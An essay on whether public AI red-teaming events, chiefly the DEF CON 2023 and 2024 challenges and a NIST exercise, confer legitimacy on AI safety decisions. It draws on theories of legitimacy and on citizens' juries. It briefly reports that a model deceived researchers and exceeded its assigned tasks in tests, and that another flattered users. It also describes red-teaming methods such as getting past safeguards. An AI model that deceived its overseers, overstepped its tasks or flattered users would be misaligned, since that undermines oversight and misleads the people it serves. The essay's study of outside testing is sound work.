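# Can public red-teaming events give legitimacy to AI safety decisions?

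## Three ways of involving the public, and the decisions at stake

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. AI companies do this to their own models before release, using staff or paid specialists. In a public red-teaming event, volunteers from outside these companies try to get false, dangerous or bigoted answers from one or more AI systems. The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House backing.

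Organisers have presented public red-teaming events as a step towards democratic governance of AI. This is a claim about legitimacy, which roughly means whether a company or government has the right to take a decision and whether the people affected accept it. Public bodies involved lay people in decisions about technology long before chatbots existed. In a consensus conference, a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes a joint report. In a citizens' jury, about 12 to 25 people who together resemble the population hear evidence over several days and answer a set question. A citizens' assembly is a larger and longer jury, often with 50 to 150 members. All three are called mini-publics, small groups of lay people who deliberate on behalf of a larger public.

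### Red-teaming, from war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces the main ideas of red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The usual example is the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for the group that modelled Soviet behaviour, against a "blue team" that represented the United States. A military red team works outside the normal chain of planning, because people have trouble seeing the flaws in plans they wrote. The US military's manual on red teaming has been titled both *The Red Team Handbook* and *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.

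Computer security specialists borrowed the idea. Their red teams map possible openings from an attacker's point of view, whereas penetration testers try to break into a particular system. Feffer and colleagues also repeat an older warning that a red team is not an audit. People who treat it as one may share less about where the weak points are.

Public red-teaming of AI inherits a division of labour from hacking, in which outsiders find faults and the company decides what to do about them. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how hackers, who had a reputation as criminals in the 1980s, then split into three groups. "White hats" worked openly with companies and governments, "black hats" kept their methods to themselves, and "gray hats" published flaws on mailing lists to shame companies into fixing them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members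 of a hacker collective, L0pht, to testify on computer security. From the mid-2000s software firms released products faster and tested them less before launch, relying on users and third parties to report faults. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were running bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

The term reached AI policy after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and required federal agencies to write guidelines for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to disclose how they carry out adversarial testing.

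In practice, the meaning of "red-teaming" has narrowed. Staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, went to DEF CON in 2024 to find out how people there used the term. They reported that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for prompting a language model and seeing how it responds (CSET, 2024). Attacking the model itself, or the software around it, counted as a separate job that requires different expertise. Some security professionals resent the change. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in that community deny that tests of fairness or ethics are red-teaming at all.

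Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises, most run by AI companies, and found three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowds of paid online workers or conference visitors, and language models set to attack other models. Experts usually had few limits on their time and sometimes tested versions of a model without its safety guardrails. Crowds had a time limit, per person or per task, and could use the model only through its ordinary interface. They tended to focus on risks that were easy to trigger, so harder ones could go untested.

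### What happens at a public event

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows four steps: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones.

Organisers usually recruit participants through an open invitation. People sign up or walk in from the host conference, and organisers may also invite students or community groups. Participants get a screen and a text box, normally connected to a finished model. Singh and colleagues emphasise that the public evaluates systems companies have already built and has no part in shaping those still in development.

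The third step depends on how organisers define bad behaviour. The 2023 DEF CON event set broad challenges that a newcomer could attempt with a single clever prompt. In 2024 the organisers of its successor, Generative Red Team 2, chose one model and a stricter test. According to CSET, a "flaw" was behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document that sets out how a model and its guardrails should behave. Language models respond partly at random, so participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, such as agreement with a bigoted statement, instructions for a crime or the release of personal data. They prompted the model using Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

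At the 2024 event, a team of judges worked through the weekend assessing each report by hand. What happens after that assessment is less settled. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosure. The public saw examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of their six cases, though one of those releases was a full set of 38,961 attacks. They suggest that organisers ask beforehand what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the reports, and who has to fix the problems.

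### The consensus conference

The consensus conference began in 1977, when the US National Institutes of Health started bringing medical experts together to agree on the state of the evidence about a treatment. In the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament had set up to assess new technologies, kept the format but replaced the experts on the panel with lay people. Other countries copied the Danish version, and its procedure has stayed fairly constant.

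The organisers pick a technology that is under political debate and appoint a planning group with varied views to keep the information balanced. They then advertise for panel members in newspapers or write to a random sample of adults. Anyone interested sends in a short letter, and the organisers use these letters to choose a panel of about 10 to 16 people of different ages, sexes, occupations and regions, leaving out anyone with a professional stake in the topic. The panel is varied, but it includes only people who volunteered.

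Briefing the panel takes two weekends. Members read introductory material, get to know each other with the help of a facilitator, and work out which questions they want answered. They also help choose the experts who will answer them, and can ask for fields or viewpoints missing from the organisers' list. This gives the panel considerable control over the agenda. For example, a panel convened to discuss the safety of a new crop can decide to ask who owns the seeds instead.

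The conference itself lasts three or four days, before an audience that may include journalists and politicians. The experts first answer the panel's questions in short talks. Panel members then cross-examine them, and the audience may also question them. After that the panel withdraws to write its report, often late into the night, looking for wording that all its members can accept. On the last day it reads the report aloud. Experts may then correct factual errors, but they may not change the conclusions. The organisers send the report to parliament and the press as non-binding advice.

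### The citizens' jury

The American political scientist Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the early 1970s, at about the time the sociologist Peter Dienel was developing a similar method, the planning cell, in Germany. The citizens' jury is based on the court jury, in which ordinary people with no special knowledge hear witnesses and reach a finding.

A jury starts with a sponsor, the body that commissions or pays for the exercise. The sponsor may be a health authority, a ministry, a charity or a company, and it does not always make the eventual decision itself. It sets the question, which Crosby's organisation called the "charge". Well-run juries also have an oversight group, with members from opposing sides, that checks the question's wording, the briefing papers and the witness list for bias.

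Organisers choose jurors by lot, a method called sortition, usually with quotas so that the group matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits. They send invitations at random, collect details from those who reply, and draw the jury from that pool. Most juries pay their members so that people who could not otherwise take the time can come. Most people who get an invitation still decline.

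Over the following days the jurors learn the ground rules and the background, hear witnesses who disagree with one another, and question them. A moderator keeps any one person from dominating. The jurors then discuss the evidence, often in small groups, and settle on answers by agreement or vote. Their report to the sponsor gives recommendations with reasons and can record a minority view. In some British juries the sponsor has signed an agreement beforehand to respond publicly and explain any recommendation it rejects.

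| | Public red-teaming event | Consensus conference | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, from a few dozen to a few thousand | About 10 to 16 lay people | Roughly 12 to 25 lay people |
| How organisers choose them | Open sign-up, or attendance at a host conference | Written applications, from which organisers pick a varied panel | By lot, with quotas to match the population |
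| How long it lasts | Anything from under an hour to a few days per person | Two preparatory weekends, then three or four days | Several days, together or spread over weeks |
| What they are asked | To make a given system misbehave | To assess a technology, through questions they write themselves | To answer a question that the sponsor has set |
| What they produce | Records of prompts and outputs, and reports of flaws | A joint report with recommendations | Recommendations with reasons, sometimes with votes |
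| Who receives it | The organisers and the developer, sometimes the public | Parliament, the press and the public | The sponsor, and usually the public |

### Who decides what about AI safety

An AI safety decision is a choice by a company or government about which AI risks are acceptable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on its builders and on the societies that govern it. In late 2026, the builders make most of these decisions themselves.

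Every other choice rests on a risk threshold, the level of danger at which a developer will hold back. In September 2026 OpenAI declined to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words that headed CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The bar was OpenAI's own. Anthropic raised its bar that autumn. A passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces explains that the company would require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. (Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably pursues what its developers intend.)

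That new standard directly concerned whether to start a training run. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company announced the delay after deciding on it.

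Outsiders notice release decisions most. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. The company dropped the launch because the model deceived researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected to a private company deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

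A developer can also choose something between release and cancellation. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that at the end of September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public and restricted who could use it. A developer may also keep a model for internal use only, which is less cautious than it sounds because a strong model can help its owner build a stronger one. Lotz reported that, under an experimental rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Here too the developer alone decides, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

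The decision to withdraw a model comes up less often. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The developer normally decides, though the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it if it doesn't comply. Recall works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can reliably get every copy back once people have downloaded the weights.

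Rule-making is the only kind of decision that governments lead, though companies have a large part in it. The European Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act. In the United States, the states have done most of the regulating so far, and Congress is debating whether federal law should override them. Amodei wants a federal law that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Amodei argues that this law should set a minimum that states may exceed.

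Meanwhile, the White House has worked by agreement with companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, each is to write minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance.

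## What legitimacy means, and the argument that public testing supplies it

In late 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run, OpenAI dropped a model and six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Someone could approve of all three decisions and still ask what gave those involved the right to make them. That question is about legitimacy, a word with two meanings.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish normative from sociological legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological, or perceived, legitimacy if people widely believe that it has that right. They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). They note that people who argue about whether the WTO is legitimate are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll would not settle.

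A decision has normative legitimacy when the decision-maker has the right to make it and the people affected have good reason to accept the result. Buchanan and Keohane call this reason "content-independent" because it holds whatever a person thinks of the rule itself. Someone who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless. Legitimacy therefore matters most to people who would have decided differently. They may criticise a legitimate institution and try to reform it, but they should not obstruct it.

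Perceived legitimacy is a matter of what people believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber thought that people accept authority because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in the rulers, or because they trust its legality. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that people who hold such beliefs feel obliged to comply even with policies they dislike and could easily evade. Without these beliefs, a government would either be ineffective or have to run a police state.

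### How legitimacy differs from legality, safety and trust

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a model that might help people make poisons, and its board decides not to release it. A few engineers disagree and publish the weights online. Years pass and nobody is harmed. The model was safe, but the engineers had no right to decide whether to release it.

In another version of the story, the board itself releases the model and announces that outside experts have tested it thoroughly, though it knows they never finished their tests. Polls show that most people approve. The release has perceived legitimacy, but people's reason for accepting it is false.

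That release might also be legal, if no law yet covers such models. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate just because it was lawfully created, partly because many of the states that consent to such bodies are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights. Legitimacy doesn't guarantee safety either. A parliament might vote, after a long and open debate, to allow a model that later does serious damage.

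Trust is also different from legitimacy. A patient can trust a surgeon's skill completely and still object to an operation she never agreed to. Similarly, someone might trust Anthropic's engineers to build a careful model without thinking that Anthropic should decide how much risk everyone else runs.

AI researchers tend to concentrate on alignment, but Abiri (2026) points out in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even when a model is well aligned, there is still the question of who had the right to set its aims. Abiri uses social media as a warning. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for online speech. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, and thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a political crisis.

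A decision can be legitimate without being the best or fairest one. Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy requires less than full justice, because people who disagree about what justice requires still need institutions they can all support. The same applies to AI, since no decision about a risky model would be legitimate if everyone had to think it correct.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

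Political scientists who study the European Union have worked out in more detail where legitimacy comes from, because the EU makes binding rules without a government that its citizens directly elect. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf names two sources. Input legitimacy comes from arrangements that make a government respond to what people want, above all elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's common problems. He links them to the phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people".

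Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between the public's demands and the final policy. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt judges this process by whether it is efficient, accountable, transparent, inclusive, and open to groups with an interest in the outcome.

A company's decision to release a model would have input legitimacy if the people exposed to the risk had helped shape the decision, directly or through representatives. It would have throughput legitimacy if the company tested the model openly, listened to outsiders and answered for its mistakes. Its output legitimacy would depend on whether the release served the public well.

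Schmidt argues that good results may offset weak participation, and vice versa, but even the best procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Scharpf is stricter about national democracies, where he thinks success on one count never fully replaces success on another.

But bad procedure can ruin a good record. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured its achievements, including its work on enlarging the EU. Schmidt suggested in an earlier article, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, that the public notices procedure mostly when it goes wrong.

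Public red-teaming opens a company's tests to outsiders, which at least improves the procedure. If Schmidt is right, that improvement would add little legitimacy to a decision that the public had no part in and that turned out badly.

A decision needs more legitimacy when more is at stake. Scharpf observes that for decades hardly anyone worried about the EU's legitimacy, and suggests this was because its policies did not seem to threaten anything voters cared much about. Policies that seriously interfere with life, liberty or property need a stronger justification. By this standard, a company needs very little legitimacy to change the tone of a chatbot's answers, and a great deal to release a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

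### Lazar's publicity requirement

Scharpf and Schmidt write about governments, but the philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar standards to anyone with power over others, including technology companies. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar asks what the powerful use their power for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to it. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for how power is used and calls the right to decide "proper authority". Normative legitimacy, in the broader sense, includes both.

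On how power should be used, Lazar thinks the powerful should use no more than they need, follow rules that people know in advance, and answer to people who can challenge and ultimately replace them. On who should hold it, Lazar thinks people have the right to govern others only if those others have authorised them democratically.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a competing theory by Joseph Raz, who thought that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. On that view, an AI company with excellent judgement about risk might need no public mandate. Lazar replies that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator, simply because he is a dictator. Anyone who sides with Raz will see less need for public participation, including red-teaming.

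Lazar's two standards lead to the publicity requirement. Any reasonably competent member of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern it follow proper rules and have the authority to govern. Lazar defends this by comparing authorisation to consent. Consent is worth little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and other people can't act on it if they never hear of it.

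Lazar gives the example of a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as special litter constables, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish. The constable can't prove that the order carries any authority, and the passer-by has no reason to treat it differently from any other stranger's order. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

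To meet the publicity requirement, a company would have to show which rules it applied, what evidence it used, who made the decision and who authorised them to make it. It would not have to explain every calculation inside its models. Disclosing how a decision was made can expose serious faults. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. A class action later revealed that the system had worked out the debts by averaging people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should never have applied.

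Some of this can happen in private. Lazar accepts that armed forces can't explain their AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but says they must explain those decisions in a secure setting to the elected representatives who oversee the military. An AI company could likewise show a parliamentary committee the test results that would be dangerous to publish.

Lazar later became more doubtful that AI companies could meet such standards. *Lecture I* (2024) describes the most powerful AI systems as so inscrutable that it is hard to see how they could satisfy even the publicity requirement. In it, Lazar also asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to build these systems.

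### The argument in five premises

In an executive summary that appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event similarly objected that AI companies usually test their models in private, so the people who make a model also decide what to test it for. They said they held the event because "a democratic governance of technology requires broad engagement with diverse stakeholders".

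Austin Carson founded SeedAI, one of the groups behind the event. In the Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Carson said that all Americans "need a say" on what AI means for their communities, and that the country could not rely on "a small group that lacks the context of our lives". The organisers also planned to use the results to help shape public policy.

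Neither statement is a complete argument. Broad engagement could be necessary for democratic governance without being enough for it, and "a say" could mean anything from a comment box to a vote. To get from there to the conclusion that a public red-teaming event makes an AI safety decision legitimate, one would need something like the following:

1. An AI safety decision contains a judgement about acceptable risk that expertise alone does not settle.
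2. The people at the event can speak for those who bear the risk.
3. The event lets them express that judgement.
4. The decision-maker must take account of it.
5. Others therefore have reason to accept the decision.

Premise 1 separates measuring a risk from deciding whether to take it. Suppose tests show that a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical once in every 10,000 attempts. Engineers and chemists can check that figure. But according to premise 1, their expertise alone cannot settle whether once in 10,000 is too often, because the answer also depends on how much people value the model's benefits and how much danger they will accept.

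This is part of a wider dispute over expert control and public participation, and *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) presents both sides. Supporters of expert control argue that scientific truth comes from testing, not agreement, and that AI develops too fast for public debate to keep up. Supporters of participation reply that many decisions about AI concern its effects on society, which people can understand without a technical education.

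Premise 2 is about who takes part. A model released worldwide may put billions of people at risk, but even a large event has room for only a few thousand. Participants might speak for everyone else because the others chose them, because they resemble the wider population, or because they know things from their own lives that developers don't. The 2023 organisers appealed mostly to life experience. They sponsored community college students and worked with Black Tech Street, which brought residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

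Premise 3 is about what participants can convey. They might reveal their views about acceptable risk through the faults they look for, the answers they report as harmful, or what they tell the organisers afterwards. Readers would then need to be able to infer those views from the results.

Premise 4 describes an obligation to take account of participants' judgement, so a company that reads the results only when it chooses to does not meet the condition. The decision-maker does not have to obey that judgement. It could instead accept a duty to respond, by promising in advance to answer each finding or recommendation publicly and explain any rejection, as the sponsors of some British juries have.

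The conclusion in premise 5 is about normative legitimacy, which means that people have good reason to accept the decision, whether or not they do. Even if premises 1 to 4 were all false, an event could lead people to accept the decision because pictures of a hall full of volunteers are reassuring. The decision would then have only perceived legitimacy, and a survey that asked only whether people accepted it could not reveal the difference.

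Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, premise 5 follows only if the decision-maker already had some right to decide, or if the event confers that right. A burglar who asks a family which paintings they would miss most, and leaves those on the wall, has consulted the people affected and taken account of their answers, but the family still has no reason to accept the burglary. Asking people for their views is not the same as asking for their permission, and for Lazar, only democratic authorisation could confer the right to decide.

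### The weaker claim: better evidence for a legitimate body

A more modest argument for public red-teaming is that it supplies evidence that helps a legitimate body decide well. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office, came close to this argument in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Mislove wrote that the 2023 event had shown how outside red-teaming could identify new risks, including bias, threats to privacy and security flaws. The organisers would give the companies the data to help them improve their models, and Mislove hoped such events would also inform the public about AI's effects.

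This claim doesn't depend on premises 1, 2 and 3. Evidence of a flaw is useful even if experts alone should judge how much risk is acceptable. The person who finds the flaw doesn't have to speak for anyone else, because a schoolchild's report is as good as a professor's if others can reproduce the flaw. That person also doesn't have to express a view about acceptable risk. A varied crowd still helps, but only because people with different backgrounds try different things and so may find different flaws.

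A milder version of premise 4 remains: the decision-maker has to receive the evidence in time and be willing to use it, but does not have to respond to the participants. Premise 5 is no longer necessary, because people's reason to accept the decision is the standing of the body that made it. In Scharpf's terms, the event contributes to output legitimacy by making a good result more likely.

The claim assumes that a legitimate body already exists. Such a body need not be elected. Scharpf notes that central banks and regulators can make policy independently because legislators have defined their purposes and powers. Those legislators can overrule these bodies, or end their independence, if the bodies persistently defy what political majorities want. A government AI regulator could have the same standing, but AI companies, which make most AI safety decisions, have no such mandate.

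### Do private companies need democratic legitimacy?

A defender of the companies could answer that the companies don't need a mandate. Nobody expects a carmaker to seek voters' approval before it launches a car. The company owns what it has built, its customers agree to its terms and can go to a competitor, and anyone the product harms can sue. On this view, OpenAI needed no more legitimacy to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra than a carmaker needs to cancel a new car.

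This is right for most product decisions, because they matter little to anyone but the company and its customers. It is also fairly persuasive for a decision to shelve a model, which exposes nobody to a new danger as long as the model stays unused.

Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that users authorise technology companies by accepting their terms and conditions. First, when people share their data, a company can draw conclusions about others who never agreed to anything, and nobody has the authority to accept the resulting burdens on their behalf. Second, consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one.

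Lazar's example of harm to outsiders concerns privacy, but the point is stronger for safety. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used the model, and they can't protect themselves by switching to another chatbot. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar adds that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it comes from them.

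When a company's products endanger third parties, someone with democratic authority should limit the risk, but the company itself doesn't have to be democratic. The defender might point out that cars endanger pedestrians too, and nobody thinks carmakers should stand for election. Legislators set speed limits and safety standards, so carmakers don't decide on their own how much danger pedestrians face. Within limits like these, a company can make decisions like any other business.

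Where lawmakers have set no limit, the company has to do the legislator's job and set one itself, as OpenAI did when it judged GPT-6.1 Astra against its own standard. Lazar concedes that companies often govern because no one else will, and that in the short run the alternative may be no rules at all. That is a good reason for a company to set a careful limit, but it doesn't give the company a right to set it for everyone.

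In Abiri's view, better internal procedures would not close this gap. Meta has an Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned opinions on the company's decisions about what people may post. Abiri thinks such a board can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but cannot justify the company having so much power over speech. A public red-teaming event run on a company's own terms has the same limitation. Abiri proposes using public law to constrain the rules companies set for their models, and giving the people affected ways to challenge and shape those rules.

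## What public red-teaming events have changed

The full argument for public red-teaming and the weaker claim both depend on decision-makers taking notice of what participants find. Organisers have run enough events since 2023 to check how often that happens.

### A scale of influence

Participants have influence when a decision comes out differently because of them. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the August 2023 event in Las Vegas. But events do leave traces, which the scale below ranks by how close they are to a decision about acceptable risk. The scale applies equally to consensus conferences and citizens' juries.

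1. No trace: nobody outside the event can point to anything that came of it.
2. Knowledge or debate: people learn something from the results, or politicians, journalists and researchers discuss them.
3. A changed document or test: someone rewrites a model card, a guideline or an official report, or builds the findings into a test that developers or governments use.
4. A changed product: a developer alters the technology itself or its safeguards.
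5. A changed rule or release decision: a government changes the law, or a company releases, delays, restricts or withdraws something it would otherwise have handled differently.

When a minister quotes a lay panel's report in parliament, the report has influenced debate. If the ministry then rewrites its guidance in response, the report has changed a document, and if parliament bans the technology, it has changed a rule.

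An event that ranks higher on the scale didn't necessarily do more good. A safety test that every developer uses may prevent more harm than a badly drafted law. A change that follows an event also isn't always a result of it, since a company may fix a fault it already knew about. Most accounts of red-teaming events come from organisers, sponsors and developers, who all want the events to have mattered. A promise to use the results therefore doesn't count here until someone reports having used them.

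### DEF CON 2023

About 2,500 people queued in the hallways before the 2023 event opened. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 of them took part over two and a half days. They held 17,469 conversations with eight language models and submitted 6,384 for grading, of which graders accepted 2,702 as successful. The organisers report an acceptance rate of 45%, but their totals work out to 42%.

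Participants chose from 21 challenges. The organisers had matched each one to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles the White House published in 2022. For example, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number came under privacy, and getting it to give false information about citizens' rights came under both safety and discrimination. Mislove wrote that the White House science office had helped the organisers design the challenges, so the volunteers were testing models against principles the government had already published.

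Participants could choose which challenges to attempt. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations and the bad arithmetic challenge 1,668, while the one on false information about citizens' rights attracted only 275. But participants were competing for points, with a $4,500 graphics card for each of the top three, which gave them good reason to pick whatever looked quick or fun. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of public concerns.

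In the summary that OODA Loop reprinted, the organisers reported that people talk to chatbots much as they talk to each other, and that the preferences and personal details they mention can unintentionally lead a model to give a biased answer. The organisers also found that the models mostly matched the harmfulness of what users typed and, unlike some social media systems, did not push users towards more extreme views.

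It is much harder to find out what the companies did with the results. The organisers did not label the conversations by vendor, so readers can't tell whose model failed at what, or check whether the next version did better. Comparisons between vendors would have been rough anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection.

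The companies were also involved in the report. Its authors, who included people from Cohere and Google, say they carried out the analysis independently. The organisers sent the report to their partners in industry, government and civil society for review before publication. There is a case for involving developers, because they know their own systems and the event depended on their cooperation. Still, the public received a summary with the names left out rather than the data the companies received.

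The paper suggests that vendors could use the data as a benchmark (a standard set of test items) to measure how often their models refuse requests or produce toxic text. Neither the paper nor Mislove describes a vendor that did so. Some vendors may have fixed faults quietly, but outsiders can't tell which of those fixes came from the volunteers' work.

Mislove makes the larger claim that the event helped to create norms for continuous outside testing. The event did publicize the idea. Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House science office, spent an hour trying the challenges and talking to students. But the leading companies had already promised the White House that they would let independent experts test their models' security. President Biden's executive order on AI came two months after the event, but the White House had backed the event as part of the same policy, so the order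 would probably have covered red-teaming whatever the volunteers found. On the evidence available, the 2023 event contributed to knowledge and debate.

### DEF CON 2024

The organisers of the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, set up a way for findings to change the model's documentation. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation, formed a "vendor panel" that sat in the room for two days and could rewrite OLMo's model card on the spot.

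*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the panel's side. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The panel considered whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Most reports were returned at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure and no wider pattern. Volunteers acted as go-betweens and helped participants strengthen their reports.

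The panel also changed its rules during the event. It introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples because participants were getting discouraged, and kept the $500 prize for systematic flaws. By the end of the first day, it had received so many similar examples that it stopped paying for the most common type. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples, benefited when it began paying for them, and was frustrated again when it stopped. He kept talking to the panel and earned $2,350 in total.

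The best-documented change began when a researcher from CSET noticed that OLMo's model card did not mention legal advice, and showed that the model gave such advice freely and made some of it up. The judges called the report promising but said it needed 20 examples, and the researcher had eight. After a second submission, the panel added a warning to the card that the model may give professional advice by accident and is no substitute for a qualified professional. The report won the prize for the best single submission.

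Here an outsider found a flaw, a body with the authority to act judged it, and a document changed as a result. No other public event has such a clear record of influence. But the change was small. The panel had deliberately filled the model card with claims that OLMo could not live up to, so that participants would have something to attack. McGregor and colleagues also mention that other OLMo documents, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. The participant's finding led to a change in the card to match the institute's existing policy, which stayed the same.

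McGregor and colleagues think the new wording makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases, but they offer no measurement of this. The lawyers had used ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and a warning in a model card protects only people who read it.

The event may also have changed the product. Participants found ways past OLMo's safeguards that its developers had not accounted for. McGregor and colleagues expect the next versions of the model and its safety filter to benefit, though the paper does not describe a repaired model. While judging the reports, the panel also discovered that the filter was running on a more permissive setting than the panel had expected.

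Sven Cattell, an organiser who leads the AI Village at DEF CON and worked on the reports of both events, said afterwards that publicly red-teaming an AI model "is not possible" because the documentation of what models should do is fragmented and their evaluations are inadequate. Slashdot reported the remark in *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. The researchers behind that criticism want a shared system for recording AI flaws, like the catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security specialists have used since 1999.

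### The US government's exercises

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped run the 2023 DEF CON event, organised it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, so the paper is largely the organisers' own account.

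The exercise was part of a pilot for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme. Participants tried to make one chatbot reveal the endings of television series, another suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules, and a third give false travel directions. NIST chose these harmless tasks to stand in for more serious risks. A plot spoiler, for instance, represents any information that a system should not reveal, such as personal data or dangerous instructions.

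NIST published its report on the pilot in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) states that five organisations submitted seven applications. Besides the red-teaming, NIST tested the applications with a fixed set of prompts and asked other people to use the applications normally. Annotators then judged 508 of the resulting conversations. In the full report, NIST (2025) concludes that it can combine expert judgements and testers' impressions into a single measure of how well an application performs in realistic settings. The worked examples label the applications A, B and C, so readers can't connect those scores to a company.

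In its questionnaire, NIST asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort these took and whether they would use the application themselves. It did not ask them whether the application was safe enough for other people to use.
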